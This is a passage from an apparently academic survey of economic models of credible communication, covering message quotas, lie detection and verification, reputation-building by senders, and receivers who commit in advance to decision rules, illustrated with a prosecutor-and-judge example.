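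Quotas also depend on a correct estimate of how common each state is. *Quota Mechanisms* (Ball and Kattwinkel, 2023) measures how sensitive quotas are to errors in that estimate. It also derives a limit on the error in decisions when the number of cases is finite, and shows that no other scheme without payments can guarantee a smaller error. Its example of a quota is a mandatory grading curve. If the curve requires 59 As but only 20 of the 100 students are strong, an employer who hires a student with an A gets a strong one only 34 percent of the time, even though the grades match the required distribution.

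### Repeated talk without feedback

A receiver who hears from the same sender many times can also enforce quotas herself by counting his messages. Jain (2026), in *Dynamic Cheap Talk Without Feedback*, studies a sender who observes a new state in each period and sends a message about it. He never sees what the receiver does, and she never learns the states. (If past states became known, she could also check his record for accuracy.)

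Jain divides time into long blocks and gives each message a quota within each block. The receiver acts on a message until the sender has used up its quota. After that, she responds as if he had sent a different message whose quota is not yet full. The sender can therefore affect only which states go with which messages, as in Lin and Liu's model. Jain's main theorem is that very patient players can get, at least approximately, any equilibrium payoffs of that one-period model. They can also get any average of such payoffs by using different quotas at different times.

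In Jain's example, if the think tank has to recommend each reform equally often, it does best by always telling the truth, which gives it 3/2. If it may recommend reform 2 two-thirds of the time, it gets 5/3, its full commitment payoff. Every sender with state-independent preferences can likewise get its full commitment payoff with the right message frequencies.

When states are independent across periods, the one-period model describes the possible long-run payoffs exactly. When they are correlated, the receiver can also check how messages follow one another, which makes further payoffs possible. In another of Jain's examples, each state lasts into the next period with probability 2/3. The sender reveals the state in odd periods and has to repeat his message in the following even period. Swapping his two messages would gain him 1/2 in an odd period but lose him 5/6 in the next, so he stays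 honest. The receiver's average payoff is 7/3, although the one-period model allows her at most 2.

The theorem relies on a notion of equilibrium that allows players to make small mistakes. Suppose the prosecutor follows his promised test in blocks of 100 defendants, with quotas of 60 accusations and 40 clearances. He will often have more than 40 defendants to clear by chance. The judge then has to convict the extra ones, although she believes they are innocent. This happens to about 2 percent of defendants in blocks of 100 and about 0.2 percent in blocks of 10,000, so her average loss is small.

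If the receiver refuses, the quotas no longer bind the sender. Jain contrasts the theorem with a 2022 result by Aditya Kuvalekar, Elliot Lipnowski and João Ramos, who require the receiver to do what is best for her after every history. Repetition then does not help a sender with state-independent preferences, so the prosecutor again gets no convictions. This stricter result seems to fit the prosecutor better, because a court would hardly convict people it believed innocent to keep a count in balance. But an investor who follows an adviser's tips might accept a few bad trades to keep the adviser in check.

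## Checks that sometimes catch a false report

Fact-checkers and tax inspectors can show that a particular report is false, which counting messages cannot do, but they miss many lies. Their checks therefore fall between cheap talk and verifiable disclosure. The effect of a check depends on how accurate it is, who pays for it and whether the receiver has committed to carrying it out.

### When a sender can tell only some lies

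*Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design* (Green and Laffont, 1986) studies a sender whose true situation, or type, determines which reports he can make. The receiver commits in advance to a response to each report. The model takes the limits on lying as given, so nobody pays for a check.

When senders can make any report, a receiver who can commit to a rule for responding can get everyone to report honestly and still achieve whatever she could under any other rule. This is the revelation principle, and it can fail when only some lies are possible.

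Suppose a department needs 10, 20 or 30 staff, and its head can pad the figure by at most one step. The receiver wants to give a grant to departments that need 20 or 30. If she gives it to every department that reports 20 or 30, those that need 10 will report 20. If she instead gives it only to those that report 30, she gets the result she wants, but only because departments that need 20 falsely report 30, which those that need 10 cannot do.

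Green and Laffont's condition excludes such cases. It requires that if type A can pass for B, and B can pass for C, then A can also pass for C. In the example, 10 can pass for 20 and 20 for 30, but 10 cannot pass for 30.

### Tests that a liar may pass

Caragiannis, Elkind and colleagues (2012), in *Mechanism Design*, let each lie succeed with some probability, instead of treating it as either possible or impossible. In Ball and Kattwinkel's (2025) *Probabilistic verification in mechanism design*, this probability also depends on which pass-fail test the receiver chooses after hearing the sender's claim. Each test has a pass rate for each true type. A sender of any type can also fail deliberately, for example by leaving a question blank, and the receiver cannot tell that the failure was deliberate.

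Suppose a shop wants to know who is a student. If it asks for a student card, 90 percent of students pass and so do 20 percent of non-students. If it asks for a university email address, the figures are 60 and 15 percent. The card is the better test, even though more non-students pass it, because the shop could ask for the card and reject a third of those who pass at random. Then 60 percent of students would pass, as with the email test, but only 13 percent of non-students would.

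Ball and Kattwinkel define a more discerning test in the same way. One test is more discerning than another for a given type if the receiver can convert its results so that this type passes as often as it would on the other test and no other type passes more often than it would there. The conversion must never make failing more attractive than passing, since people would then fail deliberately. The receiver can achieve with the more discerning test anything she can achieve by giving that type the less discerning one.

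If each type has a most discerning test, a single table describes the whole testing technology. It shows how often each true type passes as each claimed type. When honest people always pass, the table must meet one condition: for any types A, B and C, A's chance of passing as C must be at least A's chance of passing as B multiplied by B's chance of passing as C. If every probability is 0 or 1, this is Green and Laffont's condition.

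A seller can earn more by using an imperfect test to decide who gets a discount. Suppose a program is worth $100 to students and $300 to everyone else, half of customers are students, and copies cost nothing to make. Without a test, the seller does best to charge everyone $300, which brings in $150 per customer on average. With a free test that all students and 20 percent of non-students pass, she can offer a $100 student price and refuse to sell to anyone who claims to be a student but fails. A non-student who makes that claim gains 0.2 × $200 = $40 on average, so the seller can charge non-students up to $260. Her average revenue rises to $180 per customer, compared with $200 if the test were perfect. If non-students passed half the time or more, the test would not raise her revenue.

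The seller, who is the receiver here, has to commit to these prices. Once a customer admits he is not a student, she would rather charge him $300. If he expected that, he would claim to be a student.

### The prosecutor and the lie detector

In the next example, the judge makes no commitments, and the prosecutor, who knows who is guilty, cannot make any. If he accuses an innocent defendant, a lie detector exposes the lie with probability q. The detector never flags a true accusation, and it runs automatically at no cost to anyone. If the prosecutor is exposed, he loses only the conviction.

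He accuses everyone, because innocent defendants would go free anyway if he cleared them. Of every 100 accusations, 30 are true and 70(1 − q) are false but unexposed. The judge convicts on an unexposed accusation only if at least half of all unexposed accusations are true, which requires q to be at least 4/7, or about 57 percent.

Below 4/7, she acquits everyone. At exactly 4/7, the detector exposes 40 false accusations and leaves 30, so the prosecutor wins 60 percent of his cases, as he would with full commitment. Beyond that, a better detector only costs him convictions. His rate is 0.3 + 0.7(1 − q), which falls to 30 percent as q approaches 1. (Babbling is also an equilibrium.)

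A moderately accurate detector suits the prosecutor best because it clears the 40 innocent defendants he would never clear himself. His commitment to an imperfect test also cleared them. He would therefore pay for a detector that catches 4/7 of lies (about 57 percent), but not for one that catches 50 percent. The judge gets 70 of 100 verdicts right at any q up to 4/7, so she would pay only for a detector more accurate than that.

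Min and Ederer (2025), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Lie Detection*, study a detector that checks every report, including claims of innocence. When q is below 4/7, the prosecutor can win cases by calling guilty defendants innocent, because a detected lie proves their guilt. At q = 0.5, he wins 15 percent of his cases this way and the judge gets 85 percent of verdicts right. Her accuracy reaches 87 percent just below 4/7. At 4/7, however, the prosecutor accuses everyone in his best equilibrium, and her accuracy falls to 70 percent, so a better detector can make her verdicts less accurate.

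### Why a committed sender lies more

In Min and Ederer's main model, the sender also commits to a reporting rule. At q = 0.4, the prosecutor commits to accusing 50 of the 70 innocent defendants, instead of the 30 he would accuse without a detector. The detector catches 20 of these lies and misses 30, so he still wins 60 percent of his cases. The judge gains nothing from the detector because the prosecutor's 20 extra lies offset the 20 it catches.

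| Chance of catching a lie, q | Convictions, no commitment, only accusations checked | Convictions, no commitment, all reports checked | Convictions, commitment, all reports checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| 0.4 | 0% | 12% | 60% |
| 4/7 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 0.8 | 44% | 44% | 47% |
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |

Min and Ederer write in their introduction that a sender with no commitment can never get the commitment payoff, but their formulas have an exception at exactly 4/7.

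At q = 4/7, the committed prosecutor already accuses every innocent defendant. Above that, he cannot cancel the detector's effect by accusing more of them, so he also starts to call guilty defendants innocent. At q = 0.8, he does this for about 17 of the 30. The detector exposes about 13 of these lies, which proves those defendants guilty. The judge cannot tell the other 3 or so from about 3 truthful reports of innocence, so her posterior probability of guilt after an unexposed "innocent" is 0.5, and she convicts. The detector cannot protect the innocent defendants in that group, because it cannot flag a true statement.

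Lie detection can also reduce how reliable a sender needs to be when he may override his promise. The judge will convict on accusations if the prosecutor's uncaught overrides occur in at most 3/7 of innocent cases, that is, if (1 − χ)(1 − q) ≤ 3/7. A detector that catches 40 percent of lies (q = 0.4) therefore lowers the minimum reliability χ from 4/7 to 2/7.

A committed sender can avoid detection if he is allowed to be vague. The prosecutor can commit to saying "guilty or innocent" about all 30 guilty defendants and 30 innocent ones, and "innocent" about the other 40. These statements are all true, so he wins 60 percent of his cases however good the detector is. Min and Ederer show that detection is also useless when there are three or more states and the receiver has two actions, even if every message must name a single state.

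Checking the facts directly works better for the judge. If she learned the truth in 40 percent of cases, chosen at random whatever the prosecutor said, he could not offset this by lying more, and she would get 82 verdicts right instead of 70.

She would also benefit if he did not know how good her lie detector was. *An axiomatic model of robust Bayesian persuasion* (2026) allows for a sender who considers a range of possible detection rates. Suppose the prosecutor knows only that q lies between 0 and 0.4. To be sure of persuading her, he must assume the detector catches nothing, so he accuses only 30 innocent defendants. If q is really 0.4, the detector exposes 12 of them and she again gets 82 verdicts right.

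### Detectable lies when interests overlap

An adviser who partly shares the receiver's interests may have a lot to lose by lying, unlike the prosecutor, who has nothing to lose by lying about an innocent defendant. In *Lies and consequences*, Balbuzanov (2019) studies cheap talk between such an adviser and a receiver who has a known chance of detecting each lie. Full revelation can be an equilibrium even when that chance is below one half.

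For the head of department with a bias of 0.08, a 3 percent chance of being caught in a lie is enough to keep him honest. Suppose the receiver believes every claim unless she catches a lie. If she catches him falsely claiming 0.5 or more, she sets the budget at 0, and if she catches him falsely claiming less, she sets it at 1. His loss from honesty is 0.0064. In any state, his expected loss from even the best lie is at least 0.0073, because of the small risk of a very bad budget.

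The receiver doesn't have to commit to these punishments, but she does need extreme beliefs about liars. Nobody lies in this equilibrium, so Bayes' rule does not determine what she should believe when she catches a sender lying. If she assumed that he had added 0.08, she would set the budget at the true need. He would then be no worse off when caught than if he had been honest, so he would always lie. A detector this weak seems unlikely to keep a real department honest.

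In 2018, Wioletta Dziuda and Christian Salas also studied cheap talk with detectable lies. According to Min and Ederer, better detection reduces lying in that model but increases it in their own, where the sender has commitment. A sender without commitment decides in each case whether a lie is worth the risk, while a committed sender sets his rate of lying in advance and can raise it to make up for the lies that are caught.

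### Who pays for the check

In *Cheap talk and Lie detection*, Sadakane and Tam (2022) let the receiver decide, after hearing a claim, whether to pay for an inspection. If nobody lied, she would not inspect, and if she never inspected, the sender's claims would be worthless. In the equilibrium that is best for her, senders in the highest states therefore make precise, truthful claims, senders in the lowest states make the same claims falsely, and she inspects these claims at random.

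The judge faces the same problem. Suppose inspecting reveals the truth but lowers her payoff by a tenth of the value of a correct verdict. If the prosecutor accused only guilty people, she would convict without inspecting, and he would then accuse everyone. Inspection is worthwhile only if at least one accusation in ten is false, so some lying must continue unless she commits to inspecting anyway. Kattwinkel and Knoepfle (2019) analyse a receiver who makes such a commitment. Her best rule is to refuse the sender when her own information is unfavourable, unless he appeals, and to check every appeal.

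Fines shift part of the cost to the liar and allow less frequent checks. If the detector catches only one lie in ten, a fine worth nine convictions is enough to keep the prosecutor honest, and he then wins 30 percent of his cases. *Probabilistic Verification for Obviously Strategyproof Mechanisms* (2018) shows that with large enough fines, a designer can get any intended outcome from a group while checking, on average, a number of people that does not grow with the group. Ball and Kattwinkel exclude such penalties by letting the buyer walk away at any time, because unlimited punishment would make even a poor test almost as good as a perfect one.

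### When more proof acts like more commitment

A very accurate lie detector hurts the prosecutor because he already knows the truth. *Covert learning and disclosure* (Escudé, 2026) instead considers a sender who starts out ignorant and investigates in secret. He may choose any investigation, and he always wants the receiver to hold a higher belief. He cannot prove how he investigated, but he may be able to prove something about his posterior, for instance through an auditor who certifies that it is at least 0.5. Certification is free, and the receiver makes no commitments.

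Escudé's main example could describe a manager who wants money for a project with a 25 percent chance of success. The chief executive gives him nothing if she thinks the chance is below 40 percent, a small budget if she thinks it is at least 40 but below 80 percent, and a large budget if she thinks it is 80 percent or more. Getting nothing is worth 0 to him, the small budget 1 and the large budget 3. With commitment, he would choose a test that leaves her believing the chance of success is either 0 or 80 percent.

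If the auditor certifies only "at least 50 percent", that test is not credible. The manager could secretly switch to a laxer test, whose good result would mean only 50 percent, and get the certificate more often. The chief executive expects this, so she takes the certificate to mean exactly 50 percent. The manager then does best to run the laxer test.

| What the manager can prove | His possible posteriors | His average payoff |
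|---|---|---|
| At least 0.5 | 0 and 0.5 | 0.50 |
| At least 0.5, and at least 0.9 | 0 and 0.9 | 0.83 |
| Any posterior exactly | 0 and 0.8 | 0.94 |

A posterior is provable if the sender has a message that nobody with a lower posterior could send. Escudé proves that the sender gains, or at least does not lose, when more posteriors become provable, as long as he can already prove something that gets him more than the prior does. If every posterior is provable, he gets his full commitment payoff in every equilibrium. A prosecutor who starts out ignorant would then win 60 percent of his cases, because he could stop investigating when the evidence put the probability of guilt at 50 percent. A prosecutor who knows the truth cannot do that, and wins only 30 percent even with perfect proof.

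Without that requirement, being able to prove more can hurt the sender. Suppose the project's chance of success is 1/2 and the small budget is worth 2. If the manager can prove nothing, he stays uninformed and gets 2. If an auditor can certify posteriors of at least 0.9, the chief executive assumes that a manager without a certificate looked for strong evidence and failed to find it. The manager then has to look for it, and his average payoff falls to 5/3.

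The receiver does best when the sender can prove only conclusive good news, because the sender then learns everything and reveals it. If the judge accepts only proof of certain guilt, the prosecutor wins 30 percent of his cases and every verdict is right. If she also accepts certificates that guilt is at least 70 percent likely, he wins 43 percent and 87 percent of verdicts are right. She would have to commit in advance to refusing the weaker certificates, because once she saw one, she would rather convict than ignore it.

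## Reputation as a substitute for commitment

A receiver who cannot check a report when she gets it may still find out later whether it was true. If the sender expects to report again, a lie can then lose him the trust he needs next time. The question in the models below is whether the prospect of losing that trust can make a sender keep to an announced rule that nobody enforces.

### Building trust and spending it

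In *A Theory of Credibility*, Sobel (1985) considers a receiver who must decide whether to trust a sender whose motives she does not know. The sender can show that he is reliable only through his actions, so he becomes credible by repeatedly giving accurate and valuable information. Sobel also describes when the sender benefits from exploiting his reputation. Morris (2001) explains in *Political Correctness* that good advisers in Sobel's game are assumed always to tell the truth. Bad advisers, whose interests oppose the receiver's, sometimes tell the truth to build trust and sometimes lie to exploit it.

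The prosecutor can face the same choice. Suppose he brings two cases, the second worth twice as much to him as the first, and the judge learns the truth about the first defendant before the second trial. She thinks the prosecutor is equally likely to be opportunistic or honest, and an honest prosecutor always reports the truth. An opportunist no longer needs his reputation in the second case, so he accuses the defendant whether guilty or innocent. The judge therefore convicts in that case only if she is at least 4/7 sure that the prosecutor is honest, which is also the lowest reliability at which she convicts in the override model.

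If the first defendant is innocent, an opportunist clears him three times in four. Clearing him raises the judge's belief that the prosecutor is honest from 1/2 to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.75) = 4/7. If the prosecutor then accuses the second defendant, she is indifferent between convicting and acquitting, and convicts half the time. The second conviction counts double, so a half chance of it is worth as much to an opportunist as the conviction he could have won by lying in the first case. He is therefore willing either to lie or to clear the first defendant. The judge believes an accusation in the first case because only one innocent defendant in eight would face one, but she would acquit if there were no second case.

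Morris shows that a concern for reputation can also make a good adviser lie. Suppose a financial adviser may be good, meaning he shares his client's interests, or bad, meaning he is trying to unload stock, and the client thinks each equally likely. A good adviser judges an asset correctly 80 percent of the time and says what he thinks, while a bad one always recommends buying. If the adviser recommends the asset and it does well, the client's belief that he is good falls from 50 to 44 percent (0.4/0.9), because a bad adviser was more likely to recommend it. A good adviser who wants the client to listen next year may therefore advise against an asset he expects to do well. If his reputation matters enough compared with the present decision, no informative equilibrium exists.

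### Why a full public record leaves the prosecutor at 30 percent

In *Persuasion for the Long Run*, Best and Quigley (2017) assume that everyone knows the sender is an opportunist, so there are no honest types. Each period he faces a new receiver, who cares only about her own decision and sees every earlier message, usually along with the truth about each case.

This is enough to make a patient prosecutor honest. Suppose judges believe his accusations until he makes a false one, and ignore him from then on. A false accusation gains him one conviction but loses him an average of 0.3 convictions in every later case. He stays honest if each case matters at least 77 percent (1/1.3) as much to him as the one before. He then wins 30 percent of his cases, compared with none in a single round of cheap talk.

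To reach a 60 percent conviction rate, the prosecutor would have to accuse 3/7 of innocent defendants as well as all the guilty ones. But he will accuse some innocent defendants and clear others only if he is indifferent between accusing and clearing them. Since a false accusation wins him a conviction now, it must lose him one later, for example through a spell in which judges ignore him. Judges cannot excuse the false accusations that his announced rule requires, because they can see from the record that he accused an innocent man, but not whether he was following the rule or simply wanted the conviction. If they excused such accusations, he would accuse every innocent defendant and blame the rule each time. His false accusations therefore gain him nothing on balance, and his average payoff stays at 0.30.

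Best and Quigley give a general formula for the best long-run payoff of a sender who cares only about the receiver's action. They score each information structure by taking the sender's payoff from the least favourable message he uses in each state, then averaging these payoffs over the states. His best long-run payoff is the highest such average across all information structures. The think tank can get 1.5 by revealing which reform is good, compared with 1 from one-shot cheap talk and 1.67 from commitment.

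Their main theorem is that a patient sender who gains from persuasion gets his full commitment payoff, coincidences aside, only if receivers learn past states without error and his optimal policy is partitional, meaning that it never randomizes. As Kamenica and Lin note, senders with state-independent preferences who gain from persuasion almost always have to randomize to get that payoff, so they rarely get it even when receivers have a full record of past states.

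Reputation works much better for the head of department with a bias of 0.08, who would reveal everything under commitment. A lie can raise his payoff by at most 0.0064, while losing the receiver's trust lowers it by 0.0833 on each later budget. He stays honest even if each budget counts only about 7 percent as much to him as the one before, provided that the receiver later learns the true need.

Errors in the record lower even an honest sender's payoff. If later reviews are right about each defendant only nine times in ten, some correct accusations look false, and judges must punish those too. The prosecutor's average payoff falls from 0.30 to about 0.27.

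### How hiding part of the record helps

Best and Quigley offer two ways around the problem of randomization. In the first, the sender shakes a coin in a cup and looks at it before he reports, and the receiver sees it after she acts. The prosecutor could do the same with a random number, promising to accuse an innocent defendant only when the number falls in the lowest 3/7 of its range. Later judges see both the number and the truth, so they can tell a promised false accusation from an opportunistic one and punish only the latter. If reviews are accurate, the prosecutor gets his 60 percent conviction rate.

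Pei (2020), in *Repeated Communication with Private Lying Cost*, objects that the sender would need commitment power to disclose the random draw truthfully, since doing so can be against his interest. This objection applies when only the sender can see the draw, but it is weaker if the receiver can check the draw herself.

The second device is a "review aggregator", which publishes only a good or bad rating. Suppose a rating office checks the prosecutor's reports in batches of 1,000 cases and allows slightly fewer than 300 false accusations per batch. If he exceeds the limit, his rating turns bad for a fixed period, and judges ignore him. The judges see the rating but not the individual cases, and they don't know when the next check is due.

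The prosecutor does better when judges can't tell where they are in the batch. If he had much of his allowance left near the end, he would accuse everyone, and a judge who knew this would acquit. Judges who don't know their position can respond only to his average behaviour, which makes an accusation just convincing enough. He can then keep to the limit almost all the time, so punishments are rare and his payoff comes close to 0.60. The journal version, *Persuasion for the long run*, makes a stronger claim in its abstract: coarse summary statistics can support Bayesian persuasion without any loss.

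Best and Quigley connect this to a 2002 rule that made US brokerages publish the overall distribution of their recommendations. "Buy" recommendations fell from 60 to 42 percent of the total, and share prices responded more strongly to them. The rule revealed how often brokers said "buy" but not how often they were right, so it resembles a distribution audit more than a test of accuracy.

### A small chance that the sender keeps his word

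Mathevet, Pearce and Stacchetti (2022), in *Reputation for a Degree of Honesty*, return to the full record and add uncertainty about the sender's type. With a small probability, he is a "behavioural type" who reports every guilty defendant truthfully and accuses innocent ones at a fixed rate below 3/7. Otherwise he is an opportunist, who may imitate the behavioural type.

A 1992 theorem by Drew Fudenberg and David Levine implies that if the type accuses 40 percent of innocent defendants, a sufficiently patient opportunist gets at least about 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.58 in every equilibrium. If the opportunist lies exactly as often as the type would, the judges come to expect that behaviour after enough cases and convict when he accuses, so babbling cannot last.

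A single lie still reveals little about the prosecutor's type, but now this helps him. Suppose the judge thinks the two types equally likely and expects the opportunist to accuse 45 percent of innocent defendants. Her belief that he is the behavioural type falls from 50 to 47 percent after a false accusation and rises to 52 percent after he clears an innocent defendant. He has an incentive to be honest because lying lowers his reputation and honesty raises it, so the judges do not have to give up convictions by ignoring him after each lie.

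Mathevet and colleagues use proofs and computation to describe his best equilibrium. At most levels of reputation he randomizes, and he usually tells the truth less often as his reputation improves. When his reputation is very high, he exploits it by accusing everyone while the judges still believe him. With a 40 percent type, he does this only when the judges are at least 95 percent sure that he is that type.

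For any fixed degree of patience, if the behavioural type's lying rate is too close to the ideal of 3/7, the opportunist gets no more than he would with no reputation to build, except when his reputation is extremely high. The judges would trust him only if he lied almost exactly as often as the type, and a single lie would then change his reputation too little to offset the conviction it wins. Reputation also disappears in the very long run. By then a patient sender has collected most of his discounted payoff, but later judges face someone they know to be an opportunist.

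Few real people lie at a fixed random rate, so Pei replaces this type with senders who dislike lying to different degrees. Each sender privately knows how much he dislikes lying, and always values a conviction more than avoiding a lie. His payoff would be at most 0.30 if the judges also knew how much he dislikes lying. Otherwise, his best equilibrium payoff depends on the strongest dislike they think possible.

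| Highest possible cost of a lie (a conviction is worth 1) | Best payoff for a prosecutor who doesn't mind lying |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 |
| 0.2 | 0.39 |
| 0.5 | 0.49 |
| 0.9 | 0.58 |
| Approaching 1 | Approaching 0.60 |

The probability of the most scrupulous type does not affect these limits, as long as it is positive. That type gets at most 0.30, because he has nobody more honest to imitate. This also limits the other types, because he would copy them if they won too much by lying. When the highest cost is 0.5, the 0.49 corresponds to judges ignoring the unscrupulous prosecutor in 19 percent of cases and convicting 60 percent of defendants in the rest.

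In these equilibria, all types sometimes lie and sometimes tell the truth while the judges are learning about them. The most scrupulous type tells the truth more often, but he also lies, so the others can rebuild their reputations after exploiting them. Repetition can therefore reproduce the commitment payoff even though no type follows the 3/7 rule after every history.

More scruples among senders do not always help the opportunist. Once some senders dislike lying so much that they never gain from it, the possibility of an even more scrupulous type can lower the opportunist's payoff. Moderately ethical senders can then do better by imitating the strictest type, so they will agree to lie less often, and the opportunist has fewer of their lies among which to hide its own.

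### Promises about actions

A sender can also build a reputation for doing what he says he will do. In *A reputation for honesty* (Fudenberg, Gao and Pei, 2022), a firm announces what it intends to do before each customer decides whether to buy. An honest firm keeps its word whenever it can, and an opportunistic one does as it likes. Customers see the current announcement and whether the firm kept its earlier promises.

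In their example, high quality is worth supplying only when costs are low, which happens half the time. A firm known for always supplying high quality would get an average payoff of 0, while one that customers trust to announce its quality would get 0.5. Fudenberg and colleagues prove that a patient firm gets about 0.5 in every equilibrium if any of its actions may sometimes be impossible and it nearly always knows in advance which ones are.

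The theorem can fail without the first condition. If every action were always possible, there could be an equilibrium in which honest firms never made the useful promise, so a firm that made it would gain no trust. When high quality is sometimes the only possible action, honest firms must sometimes announce it. The theorem can also fail if customers see the whole history of promises and actions.

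The reputation result covers only promises that do not involve randomizing. Fudenberg and colleagues also note that a reputation for truthfully announcing the state does not by itself guarantee the commitment payoff. This suggests that the prosecutor should promise a procedure. Nobody can tell from one false accusation whether he kept a promise to accuse 3/7 of innocent defendants, but an inspector could see whether he sent the sample to the promised laboratory and published the result, even if the test was random.

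### What each result needs

| Source | What judges see of the past | Further requirement | Patient prosecutor's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best and Quigley, full record | Every message and the truth | None | 0.30 at best |
| Best and Quigley, rating | A good or bad rating | A trusted rater who checks reports | Close to 0.60 in some equilibrium |
| Mathevet and colleagues | Every message and the truth | A possible type that lies at a fixed rate just below 3/7 | Close to 0.60 in every equilibrium |
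| Pei | Every message, verdict and the truth | A possible type whose lying cost is just below the value of a conviction | Close to 0.60 in some equilibrium |

In all of these models, someone has to learn the truth later, even if only a rater. But courts often never learn whether a convicted defendant was innocent. *Marginal Reputation* (2024) studies reputation when receivers see past messages but not past states, as in Jain's model.

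The sender also needs an identity that lasts. A prosecutor who could start again under another name after each false accusation would lose nothing by lying, unless judges distrusted newcomers. *Reputation Effects with Endogenous Records* (2023) considers a seller who can easily erase bad entries from his record. He may still build a reputation if some sellers are honest, because customers can judge him by the length of his record. As his good record grows, each new entry adds less to his reputation, but he has more to lose.

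### When credibility is only a score

The receivers in these models work out what the record implies, but on many platforms buyers just look at a score. *Dynamic Persuasion* (Arcaklioglu and Eksin, 2026) models such a score for a seller of refurbished phones. The score rises a little each time he admits that a phone is bad, and falls only if someone catches him describing a bad phone as good. Buyers treat the score as the share of bad phones that he describes honestly.

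The score therefore overstates his honesty. If he lies about a share u of bad phones and others detect a share γ of the lies, the score settles at

(1 − u)/(1 − u + γu).

If 30 percent of the phones are good, 30 percent of lies are detected, and buyers weigh the two possible mistakes equally, the seller does best to lie about half of his bad phones. His score settles at 0.77, although he is honest about only half of those phones. He makes a sale in 42 percent of periods. If buyers corrected for undetected lies, he could sell in only 30 percent.

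Arcaklioglu and Eksin prove that in the limit where the score adjusts very slowly, no policy does better in the long run than holding the score at the best single level. This includes policies that repeatedly build up the score and then exploit it, because the seller loses whatever he gains by running the score down when he has to rebuild it. When the score adjusts faster, any advantage over holding it at that level is at most proportional to the speed of adjustment. In simulations, cycles do better when demand is seasonal, because the seller can build trust in quiet months and exploit it in busy ones. Alternating spells of honesty and lying also do better when switching between them is costly.

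The buyers are naive by assumption, and the seller's entire gain from managing his score comes from their naivety. In the model of Mathevet and colleagues, judges know how an opportunist will behave, but he can instead exploit his reputation because they are nearly sure that they are not facing one.

### Rare reports with high stakes

Reputation is weakest for reports that are rare and important. If the prosecutor discounts the future by 5 percent a year, the fear of losing judges' trust keeps him honest only when he has a case at least every five years or so. Even if cases are frequent, he may lie in one with unusually high stakes. If each case counts 99 percent as much as the one before, an honest reputation is worth about 30 ordinary convictions to him. He would give it up for a false conviction worth more than that, and a judge who knew the stakes would expect him to lie.

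One reply is that a sender can put his reputation with several audiences at risk. A prosecutor who also advises legislators and other courts has more to lose from a lie if they all hear about it. Reputation can then deter him from lying when the gain is larger, but only while the combined value of his future advice exceeds that gain.

Another reply is that a long record of honest reports helps the judge identify people who are honest by nature. The two-case example shows why this may not help much. An opportunist's good behaviour in the first case raises the judge's trust only to 4/7, however valuable the second case is. After the second accusation, the judge is indifferent between convicting and acquitting, so the accusation is worth nothing to her. An opportunist who is waiting for a big case has an incentive to keep a good record until it arrives.

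The objection applies to senders who would gain from misleading the receiver. High stakes instead make Morris's good adviser more honest. When the present decision matters much more to him than his reputation, he stops worrying about looking biased and says what he thinks.

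## When the receiver fixes its decision rule in advance

A dean can publish a pay scale before any professor asks for a raise, and a legislature can write rules of evidence before anyone stands trial. Here the receiver commits to a response to every possible message before she hears one, while the sender remains free to send whatever message suits him. This power cannot hurt her, because she could commit to doing what she would have done anyway. Whether it helps her depends largely on whether the sender has evidence or can only make claims he cannot prove.

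### A pay scale that does no better

In the salary example from Hart and colleagues, the half of professors without evidence are worth 60 on average, the quarter with good evidence 90 and the quarter with bad evidence 30. Without a pay scale fixed in advance, the dean pays 90 to those who show good evidence and 50 to everyone else. If her loss is the squared gap between salary and value, it averages 0.5 × 10² + 0.25 × 20² = 150.

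The dean would like to pay 30 to a professor with bad evidence and 60 to one with nothing to show. If she published those salaries, the professor with bad evidence would hide it and collect 60, and her loss would rise to 0.25 × 30² = 225. He will show his evidence only if he earns at least as much as he would by hiding it. So she could pay the two professors differently only by paying more to the one worth 30 than to the one worth 60.

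No such pay scale can be the best one. Either the professor worth 30 gets more than 30, or the professor worth 60 gets less than 60, so she could reduce her loss by narrowing the gap between their salaries. She keeps gaining until the salaries are equal. The best common salary is 50, the average value across the two groups, which is also what she pays without a pay scale.

Good evidence causes no such difficulty, because a professor worth 90 wants the dean to tell him apart from the others. In general, the dean can separate people with more evidence from people with less only when those with more are also worth more.

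### Equilibria that lean towards the truth

Hart and colleagues prove a general version of this result for what they call evidence games. In these games, the sender can show all or part of his evidence but cannot forge any, and he wants the highest possible reward whatever he knows. Whatever the receiver believes, her expected payoff rises with the reward up to a single best level and falls beyond it.

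Such a game can have several equilibria, and some are bad for the receiver. Suppose that 20 percent of professors have one accepted paper and are worth 102, while 5 percent have an acceptance and a rejection and are worth 42. These two groups replace the professors worth 90, and the rest stay as they were. Professors who can show an acceptance are still worth 90 on average, so in one equilibrium the dean pays 90 for an acceptance and 50 for silence, with a loss of 294. In another equilibrium, nobody shows anything and she pays everyone 60, with a loss of 594. She would suspect anyone who showed an acceptance of hiding a rejection.

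To exclude this second equilibrium, Hart and colleagues alter the game slightly to favor the truth. The sender gets a tiny bonus for revealing all his evidence, and there is a tiny chance that he reveals it all regardless, perhaps by mistake. An equilibrium is truth-leaning if it is the limit of equilibria of these altered games as the bonus and the chance shrink to zero. In effect, a sender who is indifferent tells the whole truth, and the receiver assumes that unexpected evidence is all the sender has. The dean would then pay 102 for an acceptance shown alone, so professors who had one would not stay silent.

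Every evidence game has a truth-leaning equilibrium, and all truth-leaning equilibria of the same game lead to the same rewards. These are also the rewards under the best rule the receiver could commit to without using lotteries. With squared losses, the professors' average salary is 60 in every equilibrium, so the dean's gain does not come from paying them less on average.

A truth-leaning equilibrium may not exist when the receiver has only a few options. Suppose the dean can only grant or refuse a fixed raise, and she should grant it to silent professors only if they are worth at least 55 on average. If she refuses them, professors with bad evidence have nothing to lose by revealing it, so they do. The remaining silent professors are then worth 60 on average, so she should grant them the raise. But if she does, professors with bad evidence hide it again and the average falls to 50, which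 is too low for a raise, so no truth-leaning equilibrium exists.

Hart and colleagues apply their theorem to the right to silence. Courts in the United States may not hold a defendant's silence against him, which commits them to ignoring some of what silence reveals. The theorem implies that this commitment cannot make verdicts more accurate. Under an English law of 1994, police instead warn suspects that staying silent under questioning may harm their defence. This argument is only about accuracy, and a legislature might protect silence for other reasons, such as discouraging police from forcing confessions.

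### When the listener can only accept or refuse

Glazer and Rubinstein (2004), in *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, studied a listener who commits to a rule for accepting or refusing a speaker's request. Whether the request is justified depends on two facts that only the speaker knows, and the listener can check just one of them. In Glazer and Rubinstein (2006), *A study in the pragmatics of persuasion*, the speaker instead chooses which single piece of evidence to present.

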